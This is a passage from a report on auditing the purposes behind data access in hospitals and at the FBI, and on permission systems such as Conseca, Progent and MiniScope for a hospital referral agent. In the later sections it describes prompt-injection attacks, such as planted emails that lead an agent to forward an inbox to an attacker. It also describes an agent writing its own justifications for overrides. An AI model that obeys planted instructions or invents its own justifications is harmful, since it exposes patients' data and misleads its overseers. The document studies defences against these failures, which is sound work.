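| Clear | Send the record, then diagnose | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 |
| Unclear | Send the record, then diagnose if the test works | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 |
| Unclear | Stop | 0 |

If the X-ray was clear and the physician sent the record anyway, no optimal plan for treatment includes that action, so the auditor has found a violation. If the X-ray was unclear, sending the record was the best choice for treatment. It was also the best choice for profit, which the authors model by giving each transfer to the practice a score of 9. The log is then consistent with both motives, so the physician has what the authors call "tenable deniability".

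The reduction for delay rules out a pointless transfer before the diagnosis but not after it, when there is no score left to delay. The authors therefore add a non-redundancy test, which rejects a plan if the physician could have stopped earlier without losing anything. An action can pass this test without being necessary. If the physician could reach a diagnosis through either an MRI scan or a specialist, neither is necessary, but whichever one the physician uses passes because it contributes to the diagnosis. A second opinion also passes if it improves the diagnosis.

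### What an auditor can prove

An auditor can sometimes prove that an access did not serve a permitted purpose, but Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove that one did, because some other purpose could nearly always have led to the same actions. This doesn't worry them much, since a person who always does what a patient's treatment requires is, at worst, doing the right things for the wrong reasons. That is less reassuring when the action is reading a record, because a doctor who has a medical excuse to open a neighbour's file still knows what is in it afterwards.

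The proof works the other way round when a rule forbids a purpose. If the hospital forbids physicians to send records for profit, the auditor can prove that a physician obeyed by showing that nobody seeking profit would have acted that way, but can't prove that one disobeyed. The authors suggest that auditors focus on behaviour that fits the forbidden purpose and no permitted one. They also think blunter rules are justified because motives are hard to prove. For example, a hospital could forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion first.

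All these conclusions depend on the model. The auditor has to know what the physician could have done as well as what the physician did, and has to put numbers on medical outcomes. The calculation also takes much longer as the number of possible situations grows. In the paper's example, a physician could read the records of people who might become patients, or study general medical literature instead. With 1,088 possible situations, one audit took at most 27 seconds on a laptop. With 16,250, it took up to 70 minutes, and that model covered a physician who remembered only the last three actions.

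The calculation can still help a hospital write rules in advance. When each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming in, reading someone's record beforehand was justified only if it improved treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying did. A hospital could therefore forbid doctors from reading records just in case, unless they have reason to expect the patient.

The method also assumes that people plan perfectly, so an honest physician who overlooks the best way to reach a diagnosis will look like a violator. The paper acknowledges that this standard is too high for people, but notes that these false alarms would at least show physicians where they could plan better.

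### Several purposes at once

People often act for more than one purpose. This causes little difficulty when they consider the purposes one after another. In an example from Tschantz and colleagues, Yahoo has promised not to contact children for marketing. It renames its games site because the new name will be easier to market, then tells all its users, including children, about the change. The authors don't count this as a breach, because once Yahoo had decided on the name, it sent the message to provide good customer service.

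Purposes that someone weighs together are harder to separate. The paper's example is a man in Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington. Driving is cheaper than flying, but he has time to drive to only one of the cities, so he flies to both. The conference reimburses only flights that are for the lecture. Its auditor could refuse to pay, since the man would have driven to Washington if he had not had the meeting. His employer has even less reason to pay for the flight to Washington.

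One test is to remove each purpose in turn and ask whether he would still have flown. Without the lecture he would have driven to New York, and without the meeting he would have driven to Washington. The test implies that each flight was for both purposes, and that the conference should help pay for the flight to New York. The paper describes this result as counterintuitive and leaves the problem unsolved.

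A doctor making a referral may similarly weigh the quality of care, the cost and the waiting time. A choice that looks wrong for treatment alone may make sense once the auditor considers cost, but each purpose the auditor accepts gives a dishonest doctor another excuse.

### Explaining an access from other records

A hospital can't build a decision model for every staff member and every patient. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) uses evidence that hospitals already have. Most legitimate accesses to a medical record have a cause recorded elsewhere in the database. If Dr Dave opened Alice's record and the appointments table shows that she had an appointment with him, the appointment explains the access.

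An explanation in this sense is a path through the database from the patient to the user who opened the record. Here, the path runs from Alice to her appointment to Dr Dave. It isn't enough for Alice to have had an appointment with somebody, because that alone doesn't connect her to Dr Dave. A longer path might run from Bob to an appointment with Dr Mike, then to the paediatrics department and to Dr Dave, who also works there.

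A template is a general form of path, such as "the patient had an appointment with the user". The researchers wrote some templates by hand and developed software to find them. The software starts from the patient, adds one link at a time and counts the accesses that each path could explain. It drops any path that could explain too few, which in the main test meant under 1% of accesses. From six days of data it produced 277 templates, few enough for an administrator to review.

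The data covered one week at the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. Appointments usually named a doctor but not the nurses who worked with that doctor, so the researchers grouped staff who tended to open the same patients' records. One group consisted of cancer centre staff. Another consisted of psychiatric staff and included medical students, some of whom were probably training there that week.

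With these groups, the authors could explain over 94% of accesses on the last day of the log. However, most accesses in the log were repeats, in which a user opened a record that the same user had opened before, and the authors counted the earlier access as an explanation. First accesses were much harder to explain:

| Evidence | First accesses explained |
|---|---|
| An appointment, visit or document that names the user | About 11% |
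| Automatically found templates with two links | 34% |
| Templates with three links | 51% |
| Templates with four links, including staff groups | 73% |

The first figure covers the whole week, and the others cover its last day. The automatically found templates also drew on laboratory, medication and radiology records. The authors added these records after noticing that many unexplained accesses came from departments that serve the whole hospital.

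### What explained and unexplained accesses show

An unexplained access is a reason to look further, but weak evidence of wrongdoing. At Michigan, the department with the most unexplained accesses included nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital, and the data didn't record why each nurse had treated a patient. Anaesthesiology was also near the top. Some explanations may arrive late. Fabbri told Healthcare IT News, in *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*, that a doctor may see a patient and not write the note until 24 hours later. If 6% of the week's accesses remained unexplained, the hospital would have about 270,000 to consider.

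An explained access may still be improper. If an employee looks up a neighbour without a good reason on Monday, that access explains a second one on Tuesday. An appointment can explain why a doctor opened Alice's record, but not why the doctor then read her psychiatric notes. The physician who sends X-rays to a private practice would also pass the check, because the physician is treating the patient. The software also infers the staff groups from who opens the same records, so colleagues who regularly snoop on the same patients could look like a team.

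To test for false explanations, the researchers mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses, each pairing a random user with a random patient. When they used broad staff groups with appointments, visits and documents, about 93% of the explained accesses were real. That share fell to 66% after they added laboratory, medication and radiology data. Even the 93% result is little evidence that the method would catch snooping, because snoopers usually pick a relative, a colleague or a celebrity, and they may well share a department with someone who is treating that patient.

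False explanations matter more if nobody looks at explained accesses again. Fabbri and Lefevre (2013), in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, extended the system to use patients' diagnoses and filtered out explained accesses so that compliance officers had fewer to review. This filtering is sensible, but a hospital should also check a random sample of the accesses it removes.

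### Auditing the referral agent

Suppose the hospital's agent has sent the referral letter, and the log shows that it opened an eight-year-old psychiatric note while preparing it. A query audit would easily find this access if the hospital logs its tools' queries and keeps past versions of the records. It is harder to audit an agent that gathers information through dozens of small tool calls, because judging each query alone would miss a lot.

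The rule for batches suits agents better, because the hospital's software can attach a task number to every call an agent makes, while an auditor of human staff has to guess which queries belong together. An auditor of agents would also need batches that span tasks, in case the agent collects a name in one task and a diagnosis in another. The assumption that users have no outside knowledge is clearly false for a language model. An agent that reads a prescription for metformin can infer that the patient probably has diabetes without seeing the disease column. A doctor could do the same, so for both agents and doctors the audit expression should also cover data from which someone could infer the illness.

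Explanation-based auditing would need more changes. Patients don't have appointments with agents, so the log has to name the doctor who gave the task. The audit could then trace a path from the patient to the referral order, to the doctor, to the agent's task. This would work well for catching an agent that opened the wrong patient's record. It wouldn't show whether the agent needed to read the psychiatric note, because the referral order justifies opening the patient's file but doesn't specify which parts the task required.

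Two of the Michigan templates would be dangerous if applied to an agent. One accepts a user's earlier access to the same record as an explanation. If every task runs under one shared account, the agent will soon have opened most patients' records, and nearly all its later accesses will count as repeats. The hospital should therefore look for repeats only within a task. The other template accepts a document written by the user, so an agent that opens the wrong record and drafts a letter about that patient would create its own explanation. The evidence should come from records that the agent cannot write, such as an order that only a doctor can sign.

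The planning method may suit agents better than people in some ways. Engineers already use Markov decision processes to plan the actions of machines, and an agent has a narrower task than a physician's working day and a known list of tools. But an agent built on a language model doesn't normally calculate an optimal plan. It may repeat a search or open a document with a misleading title, and a strict test would treat these wasted steps as violations. The hospital would need to allow some inefficiency, and it would still have to decide how to score a good letter. The test would be most useful for flagrant cases, such as a prompt injection that led the agent to copy the file to an unknown address, because that step could not have improved the referral.

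The hospital can also run an experiment that is impossible with a physician. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, extends their theory to information that someone receives but must not use. In their example, an advertising network has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing, but its database returns gender along with other details. One advertisement scores 9 with women and 3 with men, another has the reverse scores, and a third scores 7 with everyone. If half the visitors are women, the first two each average 6 when gender is ignored, so the network should show everyone the third. If it shows women the first, its behaviour doesn't fit the promise.

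The authors reason from behaviour because an auditor often can't inspect or rerun whoever they are auditing. They note that software engineers have access to the program, so they can test for information use by simulating several runs. A hospital that controls its agent could do the same. It could restore the records as they were, give the agent the same task with and without the psychiatric note, and compare the letters. It would need to repeat each test many times, because a language model can produce different letters from identical material. It would also need the same version of the model, which an outside supplier may have withdrawn by then.

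If the letters differ consistently, the note influenced what the agent wrote, and a clinician can judge whether it should have. If they don't, the agent may still have had a good reason to open the note, just as a physician may be right to order a test that finds nothing. The auditor then has to ask what the agent could have known before opening the note, such as its title and date, the reason for the referral and the documents the agent had already read.

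## How purpose rules and logs have worked in hospitals and at the FBI

Hospitals have applied purpose rules and access logs to human users for about twenty years, and the FBI follows similar rules when it searches foreign-intelligence data. Their experience shows what people do when software requires them to give a reason, and how much of the log reviewers manage to check.

### When the exception becomes routine

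*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined logs from a Norwegian hospital system that relied heavily on exception access, which let staff override the normal rules. Staff did this so often, and in so many parts of the hospital, that Rostad and Edsberg no longer considered these uses exceptions. They also thought it infeasible to audit the log for misuse, because it was huge and staff had either picked their reasons from a ready-made list or written something uninformative.

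Rostad later studied eight hospitals in central Norway. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis, reports second-hand that exception access made up 17% of all record look-ups there in one month. A separate project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, found that staff used an exception for about 15% of the documents they opened.

Norwegian systems have an emergency override, which usually makes the user write a reason and re-enter a password, but staff used it for fewer than one look-up in a thousand. The 17% came from a general override, which lets the user continue after picking a reason from a list. It is meant for ordinary work that the access rules didn't cover, such as answering a question from a patient's relative or seeing a patient on another ward.

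That reason is effectively an access purpose. At Rikshospitalet, a third of the people who used the override most did not consciously choose a reason, and an auditor can learn little from one clicked out of habit. In the project's interviews with 17 heavy users, about half called the step irritating and the rest said you get used to it.

Hospitals tolerate this because a wrong refusal can harm a patient. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) note that blocking legitimate access may even lead to deaths. Hystad, drawing on Rostad, contrasts hospitals with railway signalling and nuclear plants, where software refuses doubtful requests. Strict logging can also harm care. In one Norwegian survey that Hystad cites, 14.7% of respondents agreed at least slightly that the existence of a log had stopped them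 from reading information they should have read for their work.

Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), recommends fitting access rules to the process of care, so that permissions change as the patient's treatment does. The exception log helps with this even when it doesn't help catch snoopers. If nurses on one ward keep overriding the rules to read another ward's notes, the hospital can work out what they need and permit it without an override.

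The referral agent could run into the same problem. Suppose the patient's latest heart scan belongs to another department and the database blocks access to it. A doctor would pick a reason for the override and open the scan. An agent with the same override could write its own reason, just as it can write its own purpose clause, and the log would look much better than the one Rostad and Edsberg studied but be no more reliable. Sending the request to the doctor would be safer, although a doctor who gets too many requests will start approving them without reading them.

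### How much of a log anyone can check

The Norwegian guidance *Fact sheet 14 Access control* tells organisations to document the justification for each emergency override and follow up every case as a breach of normal procedure. A hospital can do that for a few dozen cases, but not for the general override. Staff at Rikshospitalet made over a million record look-ups in October 2010, and if 15% of them were exceptions, the hospital would have had roughly 150,000 to review for that month. Hystad reports that in practice hospitals mostly spot-checked, or looked at the records of well-known people and of patients who had asked.

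Software can narrow the search with rules about what looks suspicious, such as an employee opening the record of a relative or a co-worker. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) tested such rules on 8 million accesses from one week. Some flags came up more often than theoretically expected. Five simple clinical reasons, applied much as in explanation-based auditing, could account for only 16% to 43% of the flagged accesses.

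Those percentages are minimums, since more data might explain more accesses. For instance, hospital employees often become patients where they work, and a colleague then has to open their record to treat them.

Reviewers still have to deal with whatever remains. If the rules flagged one access in 1,000, an illustrative rate, there would be 8,000 flags in the week, and the five reasons would remove between 1,280 and 3,440 of them. At five minutes each, the rest would take 380 to 560 hours, or about 10 to 14 full-time reviewers. A review would probably take longer if the reviewer had to phone someone.

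A pilot at Oslo University Hospital ranked accesses by how unusual they were. Hystad reports that the software scored about 7.3 million look-ups against eight suspicious patterns and gave 150 of them an especially high score. Clinic managers followed up 29. That workload is manageable, but the figures don't show how many improper accesses scored too low for anyone to review.

Scoring works best when the misuse is extreme. CMS, which runs the US Medicare programme, describes a case in which someone used an emergency-room employee's login to view summary information on more than 763,000 patients between late 2009 and July 2011. Other employees in the same job normally opened about 12,100 records in that period. The log made it easy to show the FBI this difference, but by then the viewing had gone on for well over a year.

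### Warning people who snoop

Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, tested the effect of quickly warning employees flagged for snooping. From January to July 2018, the monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees who had opened the records of patients they were not treating. On the night they were flagged, 219 of them received an email saying that the hospital had identified them as having opened a record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email.

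Four of the warned employees (2%) opened a record improperly again during the trial, compared with 90 of the unwarned employees (40%). The unwarned group committed 326 further violations.

The paper calls the trial nonrandomised, but its methods section describes the warned employees as "randomly selected" without explaining how. If someone chose who got the email, the groups may have differed from the start. The statistics paragraph describes a test of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which must belong to a different study. Culbertson also ran Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records, so he had a commercial interest in the result. The gap between 2% and 40% is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the figures come from one hospital and include only the violations its monitoring system caught.

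Of the unwarned employees' 326 further violations, 313 (96%) involved the patient whose record they had first opened. One rule in the Michigan study counted a user's earlier access to a record as an explanation for a later one. If the hospital's auditors had used that rule, they would have excused those 313 violations.

The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the email worked before anyone was punished. But employees could guess that punishment might follow, and the hospital did eventually discipline all the offenders. HealthITSecurity's *Employee Email Warnings Reduce EHR Snooping, Unauthorized PHI Access* also mentions a Huntington Hospital employee who faced a criminal charge for snooping.

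### Letting patients read the log

*Nationwide citizen access to their health data* (Nøhr, Parv and colleagues, 2017) describes how Denmark and Estonia show patients who has opened their records. This spreads the work of reviewing the log across the population, and patients know things that a hospital auditor doesn't. For example, a woman who sees that a dermatologist opened her file in March knows whether she saw a dermatologist then, and she may recognise the dermatologist as her former husband.

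Estonia relies mainly on patients to notice and report anything suspicious. Patients can also close access to single documents, or to their whole record except urgent information such as allergies.

In Denmark, patients get a letter if a GP or specialist who has no treatment relationship with them opens their record, so they don't have to check the log themselves to find out. The system detects treatment relationships from hospital admissions, payments to GPs and a national database of referrals. Auditors also check a random sample of log entries twice a year. They find a small number of abuses annually, a few of which are serious enough to end in a criminal sentence. The low number could mean that Danish doctors rarely snoop or that the checks miss most of those who do. A doctor who is treating a patient can read more of the file than necessary without triggering a letter.

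The usefulness of a patient's access log depends on its detail. Nøhr and colleagues found that in Australia the log named the organisation that had opened a record but not the clinician, so a patient of a large hospital would have had little chance of spotting a nosy neighbour on its staff. An entry that listed only "hospital AI agent" would have the same defect.

There is little evidence on how much misuse patients detect. *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* surveyed people in four countries, and 31 respondents in Estonia (9.4%) said someone had seen records they did not want to share. That person could have been a relative looking over their shoulder, so the figure does not measure snooping by staff.

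### The FBI's searches for Americans

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows intelligence agencies to make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. When an American writes to one of these targets, the agencies collect that message too, and FBI staff can search the collection for the American's communications without a warrant. The government collects the data to watch foreigners, and the dispute is over what else it may use the data for.

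The FBI's rules traditionally allowed a search for an American if it was reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. In 2024 Congress banned most searches that look only for evidence of a crime.

For years, FBI staff largely decided for themselves whether a search met the standard. In an opinion made public in May 2023, the court that oversees Section 702 described more than 278,000 improper searches, which the FBI said predated its reforms. In one case, an analyst searched for about 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign because the campaign was supposedly a target of foreign influence. Government reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had sufficient ties to foreign influence. The analyst had given a permitted purpose, so a check that only compared the stated purpose with a list of permitted ones would have allowed all 19,000 searches.

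The FBI's software used to search Section 702 data by default alongside other databases. Changes in 2021 and 2022 required staff to choose to include that data. Staff also had to write a reason for a search about an American, and to get approval in advance for large batches of searches and for searches on sensitive subjects such as politicians. By 2023 the FBI was citing reviews that found more than 98% of searches had followed the rules. Congress wrote the FBI's approval procedures into law in 2024.

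That rate is hard to compare with the 278,000, which is a count of known violations over a different period. As a rough guide, 2% of the FBI's 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022 would be about 2,400 improper searches. That would be a very large improvement, but it could still affect many people.

The total number of searches then fell much further, to 5,518 in 2024. It rose 34% to 7,413 in 2025, though the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote that it had "slightly increased". These totals include both proper and improper searches, so the 95% fall in the two years to 2024 doesn't mean that violations fell by as much.

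Supporters of the programme cite the fall in searches as a sign that internal controls work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups still want a court order before each search of Americans' private communications, because the FBI currently approves its own searches. Staff may have stopped making improper searches, but they may also have given up useful ones to avoid the paperwork or the risk of a reprimand, as some Norwegian health workers did with patient records. The totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. That would require examining the searches that staff considered but did not make, which logs don't record.

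The law lapsed on 12 June 2026. Collection continues under a one-year certification from the court, which the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates will run until 17 March 2027. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to renew the law before the new Congress takes office. One plan is to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, but as of 18 November negotiators had not settled whether to include it. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, objects that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme if Congress waited.

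### What depends on the user being a person

Several of these results would not hold for AI agents. The emergency-room login stood out because people work slowly. If the other employees opened 12,100 records each in about 20 months, they averaged roughly 30 per working day. An agent that writes referrals for a whole hospital could open that many in a minute, so it would look as suspicious as the thief on its first morning. The hospital would do better to compare the records an agent opens with the work it has been assigned. An agent with 40 referrals to write should open 40 patients' records, and the hospital should find out why it opened any others.

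The rules that flag relatives and co-workers are also designed to catch people who are curious about someone they know. An AI agent has no personal ties to patients and is more likely to open the wrong record because of a confused search or a planted instruction. That record could belong to any patient in the database.

The email trial's result depends even more on the users being people. The warned employees learned from the email that their jobs, professional licences and reputations were at risk. An agent has none of these to lose, and a warning would probably not change what it does in its next task. The warning should instead go to the doctor who gave it the task and the engineers who maintain it, since they have careers to protect. It should also go out faster than overnight, because a fault in an agent's instructions could affect every patient it handles until someone corrects it,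 whereas the unwarned employees kept returning to one patient.

Fear of sanctions probably also helped the FBI's written-reason requirement work, because a false statement on an official form can end an agent's career at the bureau. The effort of writing a reason also discourages idle searches, but that effort is negligible for a language model, which can produce a paragraph of justification in a second.

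The change to the FBI's default settings works without any of this. Once the software stopped including Section 702 data automatically, staff could no longer search it by accident. A hospital can do the same by leaving psychiatric notes out of the referral agent's searches unless the doctor asks for them. The Danish check also applies to AI agents, because it compares an access with admissions, payments and referrals, which works whether or not the user fears getting caught.

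## Working out what an agent may do from the task it was given

A database's purposes come from a list fixed in advance, but the hospital's agent gets its task as a sentence. A stated purpose, a registered account or the doctor's click can establish that the work is a referral, but not which documents the agent may open or which address it may write to.

Ordinary software permissions are also too broad to determine what an agent may do for a given task. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues contrast permission to make bank transfers with permission to make only the transfer that a task implies, such as $100 to Bob.

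Several research systems try to derive the narrower permission from the task. In each, ordinary software checks every tool call against a set of limits. The systems differ in where the limits come from and who can change them once the agent has started work.

### Writing the rules before the agent starts

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype that uses a language model to write a new policy for every task. The policy is a set of rules about which tool calls the agent may make. The model writes it from the user's request, the tools' documentation and some "trusted context", meaning information that the developer believes an attacker can't alter. In the prototype, this included the date, the users' email addresses and the names of files and folders. The model that writes the policy never sees the contents of emails or files, although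 the agent does.

For each tool, the policy states whether the agent may use it, what conditions the call's arguments must meet, and why. Arguments are a call's details, such as the recipient of an email. In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer any urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It doesn't let the agent delete email. A simple program then checks each proposed call against these conditions. The program contains no language model, so a planted instruction can't make it allow a forbidden call. If the program blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try something else.

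The researchers wrote 20 tasks involving files and email, such as backing up important files, and averaged the results over five trials:

| Policy | Tasks completed (of 20) | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes to anything | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column covers a test with a planted email in which an employee asked for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. The agent without a policy forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The test used only one planted email, so it doesn't provide an attack success rate. The agent completed about two fewer tasks out of 20 with Conseca, which sometimes blocked steps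 that a task didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file before filling it, and the basic agent couldn't find another way.

For the referral, a policy of this kind could let the agent read one patient's records and send email to one address from the staff directory. But the hospital would have to be careful about what it trusts. If it stores scanned letters under file names chosen by the sender, an outsider could use a file name to pass text to the model that writes the policy.

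Some tasks can't be turned into rules in advance. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. The policy model isn't allowed to read that email, so it can't predict which tools the agent will need. A doctor who tells the agent to "include whatever the specialist asked for last time" creates the same problem.

### Changing the rules during the task

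*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. This involves summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Search for the email with the list | None |
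| After reading the list | Also read recent emails, look up Slack details and send Slack messages | Expansion, needs approval |
| After finding the user's Slack name | Send Slack messages only to that name | Narrowing, automatic |
| After reading an email with a planted instruction | The same as before | None |

The planted instruction is for the agent to forward the inbox to an attacker. The language model that updates the policy may detect the attack. If it doesn't, it will propose a rule that allows the agent to send email, and a separate program will classify that proposal as an expansion of the agent's permissions.

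The program works with the set of all tool calls that a policy allows. If P is the old policy and P′ the proposed one, the proposal is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that every call the new policy allows was already allowed. Anything else is an expansion. There are too many possible calls to compare one by one, so Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true. The solver looks for a call that P′ would allow and P would not. The language model can therefore propose a bad rule, but it can't pass off an expansion as a narrowing. An organisation can also add fixed rules of its own, and no task policy can bring back a call that they forbid.

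Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents banking, travel, chat and office tasks and plants malicious instructions in the material they read. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every expansion to imitate a user who clicks "yes" to everything. They say task completion was maintained on both benchmarks, with at most a marginal loss when they tried other agent models without an attack.

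Most of the reduction came from the first policy, which cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5% without any later updates. This is encouraging for referrals, because the doctor names the patient and the recipient at the start. The rules on arguments also mattered. A rival defence that removed whole tools let more attacks through and completed fewer tasks, because it could only allow all email or block all of it.

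The researchers excluded from these results two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that stay within the agent's permissions. In the hospital, a planted line that persuaded the agent to play down a diagnosis would pass every check, since the letter would still go to the right specialist. How much Progent helps also depends on the agent's model. Without any defence, only 6.8% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, and Progent reduced that to 0.5%.

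### Who may widen the grant

The agent learned from the to-do list what the user wanted done, but it got the extra tools only because someone approved them. Zhou and Zhang apply their principle about outside material by separating choices within a grant from expansions of it. Looking up the named specialist's address is a choice within the grant, but following a request in an old clinic letter to copy in a second consultant would expand it. The request may be reasonable, and the agent can pass it on to the doctor, but it can't act on the request alone.

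The rule has to be this strict because people other than the doctor can add text to a patient's file. Other clinics send letters, patients fill in forms, and strangers can email attachments. If text in the file could expand the agent's permissions, any of them could write instructions that the agent would carry out with the doctor's authority.

Limiting the form of the text doesn't help much. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". A "yes" is still enough to release confidential data, so the system has to check whether the source has the authority to approve it. A scan stamped "approved" isn't sufficient authority, but a signed order in the hospital's own system might be.

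The person who gave the task can usually widen the grant within the limits set by the organisation. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat the human user as the source of legitimate authority, but note that a user may request something the organisation's policy prohibits. The referring doctor could add a second specialist to the grant. Sending the scan report to an outside summarising company would need approval from whoever sets the hospital's policy on such companies, even if the doctor agreed.

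People can also authorise some flexibility in advance. Zhou and Zhang suggest that a workflow could accept instructions from a manager's task list within a bounded set of actions. A hospital could let the agent supply any blood results that the specialist requests by letter, provided they are this patient's and go back to this specialist. The specialist is then selecting from what the doctor has already permitted. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for coding agents, in which the system fixes the maximum authority for the whole task before any project text or tool output is available. That would suit routine referrals, because the doctor knows the patient and the recipient before the agent opens anything.

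### Tying each call to one request

A policy on tool calls doesn't by itself tie a call to the request that justified it, so an agent could carry permissions over from a morning referral to an afternoon billing question. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* addresses this with short-lived certificates. Each certificate is a record on the server that contains the identity of the user and session, the allowed and forbidden kinds of action, the records covered, limits on the effects, a confidence score, an expiry time and a code computed from the exact text of the request. The paper's sample certificate lasts five minutes.

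The paper recommends splitting a request with several steps, so that permission to look for something doesn't include permission to act on it. The referral would need two certificates, which might look like this:

| Field | To prepare the letter | To send the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Issued when | The doctor gives the task | The doctor approves the finished letter |
| Allowed actions | Read, summarise, create a draft | Send |
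| Forbidden actions | Send, delete, change records | Read further records, delete, change records |
| Covers | One patient's records | The approved letter |
| Limit on effects | One draft | One email to the named specialist |
| Expires | After 30 minutes | When the email has gone |

Before the agent plans its work, the server uses the certificate to hide tools that the request doesn't justify. When the agent proposes a call, the server checks the kind of action, the records and the likely effect against the certificate. It can then refuse the call, ask the user to clarify, save a draft for review, preview the effects, ask for confirmation or carry out the call.

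A certificate can only restrict an agent's authority, because each call must also pass the organisation's ordinary permissions. If the model that interprets requests writes a much too broad certificate for the referral, the agent still can't reach the payroll system. But it might be able to read every patient record that a referral agent is ever allowed to.

The paper's main test combined the certificates with an existing gateway that holds risky actions for review. Three open-weight models each attempted 34 invented tasks three times, making 306 trials in all. Of these, 198 involved an attack or an ambiguous request. No unsafe action went through, but the system accepted 40 unsafe drafts, which then waited for a reviewer. The other 108 trials involved legitimate requests, and the agent completed none of them. It produced a draft for review in 36, and in 67 it failed because it wrote an invalid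 tool call.

Preventing all unsafe work means little if a system also finishes no legitimate work. The test also had no comparison run without certificates. In a separate test with scripted requests, the gateway alone let no unsafe actions complete, so the certificates may not explain why none were completed in the first test. The test with certificates is better evidence about drafts. An unsafe draft has no effect until someone approves it, but it can mislead the reviewer, so the paper counts it as a failure.

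The paper compares certificates with purpose-based access control and calls the certificates "purpose-like", though each covers only one request for a few minutes. Neither a certificate nor the purpose check controls what happens to the data once the agent has received it.

### Fitting permissions to a plan

A system can also wait until the agent has a plan, and then work out which permissions the plan needs. MiniScope (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this using OAuth, the standard that lets people authorize one application to act on their account with another. OAuth divides access into "scopes", each covering certain functions. For instance, an email service might have one scope for reading messages, another for sending them and a third for full access, including deletion.

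MiniScope treats a scope as more sensitive if it covers more functions. When the agent submits its plan, MiniScope looks for the least sensitive set of scopes that covers every call. If the plan is to search messages and send a reply, MiniScope should choose "read" and "send" over "full access". It finds this set with integer linear programming, a standard method for finding the combination of yes-or-no choices that gives the lowest total. The user approves any scope the agent doesn't already have, and MiniScope blocks calls outside the approved scopes.

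The researchers generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and compared MiniScope with language models asked to choose the permissions. Proprietary models found the best set in 70% to 83% of cases, and open-source models in 20% to 34%. MiniScope also identified six existing connections between AI systems and other services that had more permissions than they needed. The evaluation covered permissions, speed and user effort but didn't measure an attack success rate that could be compared with Progent's.

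MiniScope can't be more precise than the scopes it works with. If the scope for sending email doesn't name a recipient, an agent with that scope can send the referral letter to anyone. Zhu and colleagues accept this in exchange for asking users fewer questions. There may also be more than one minimal set of scopes. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether the best set is unique. If one set includes the calendar and another includes the contacts list instead, neither contains the other, and the weights assigned to the scopes determine which one the user sees.

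### Choosing the plan first

Fitting permissions to a plan doesn't help if the plan is needlessly intrusive. Two plans could both produce an acceptable referral letter:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | The latest clinic note, the medicines list and the scan report | The patient's whole file |
| Summarises the scan report | Itself, on the hospital's system | Through an outside company |
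| Sends the letter to | The named specialist | The named specialist |
| Organisations that receive data | The specialist's | The specialist's and the outside company |

If an agent proposes a plan that needs access to a whole file and permission to use an outside company, a perfect permission system will grant both, even though the task requires neither. Least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs, therefore has to start with the choice of plan.

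Zhou and Zhang write this as a condition. For a goal *g*, the agent should choose a plan π such that

π ∈ Π_q(*g*) and A(π) ⊆ G

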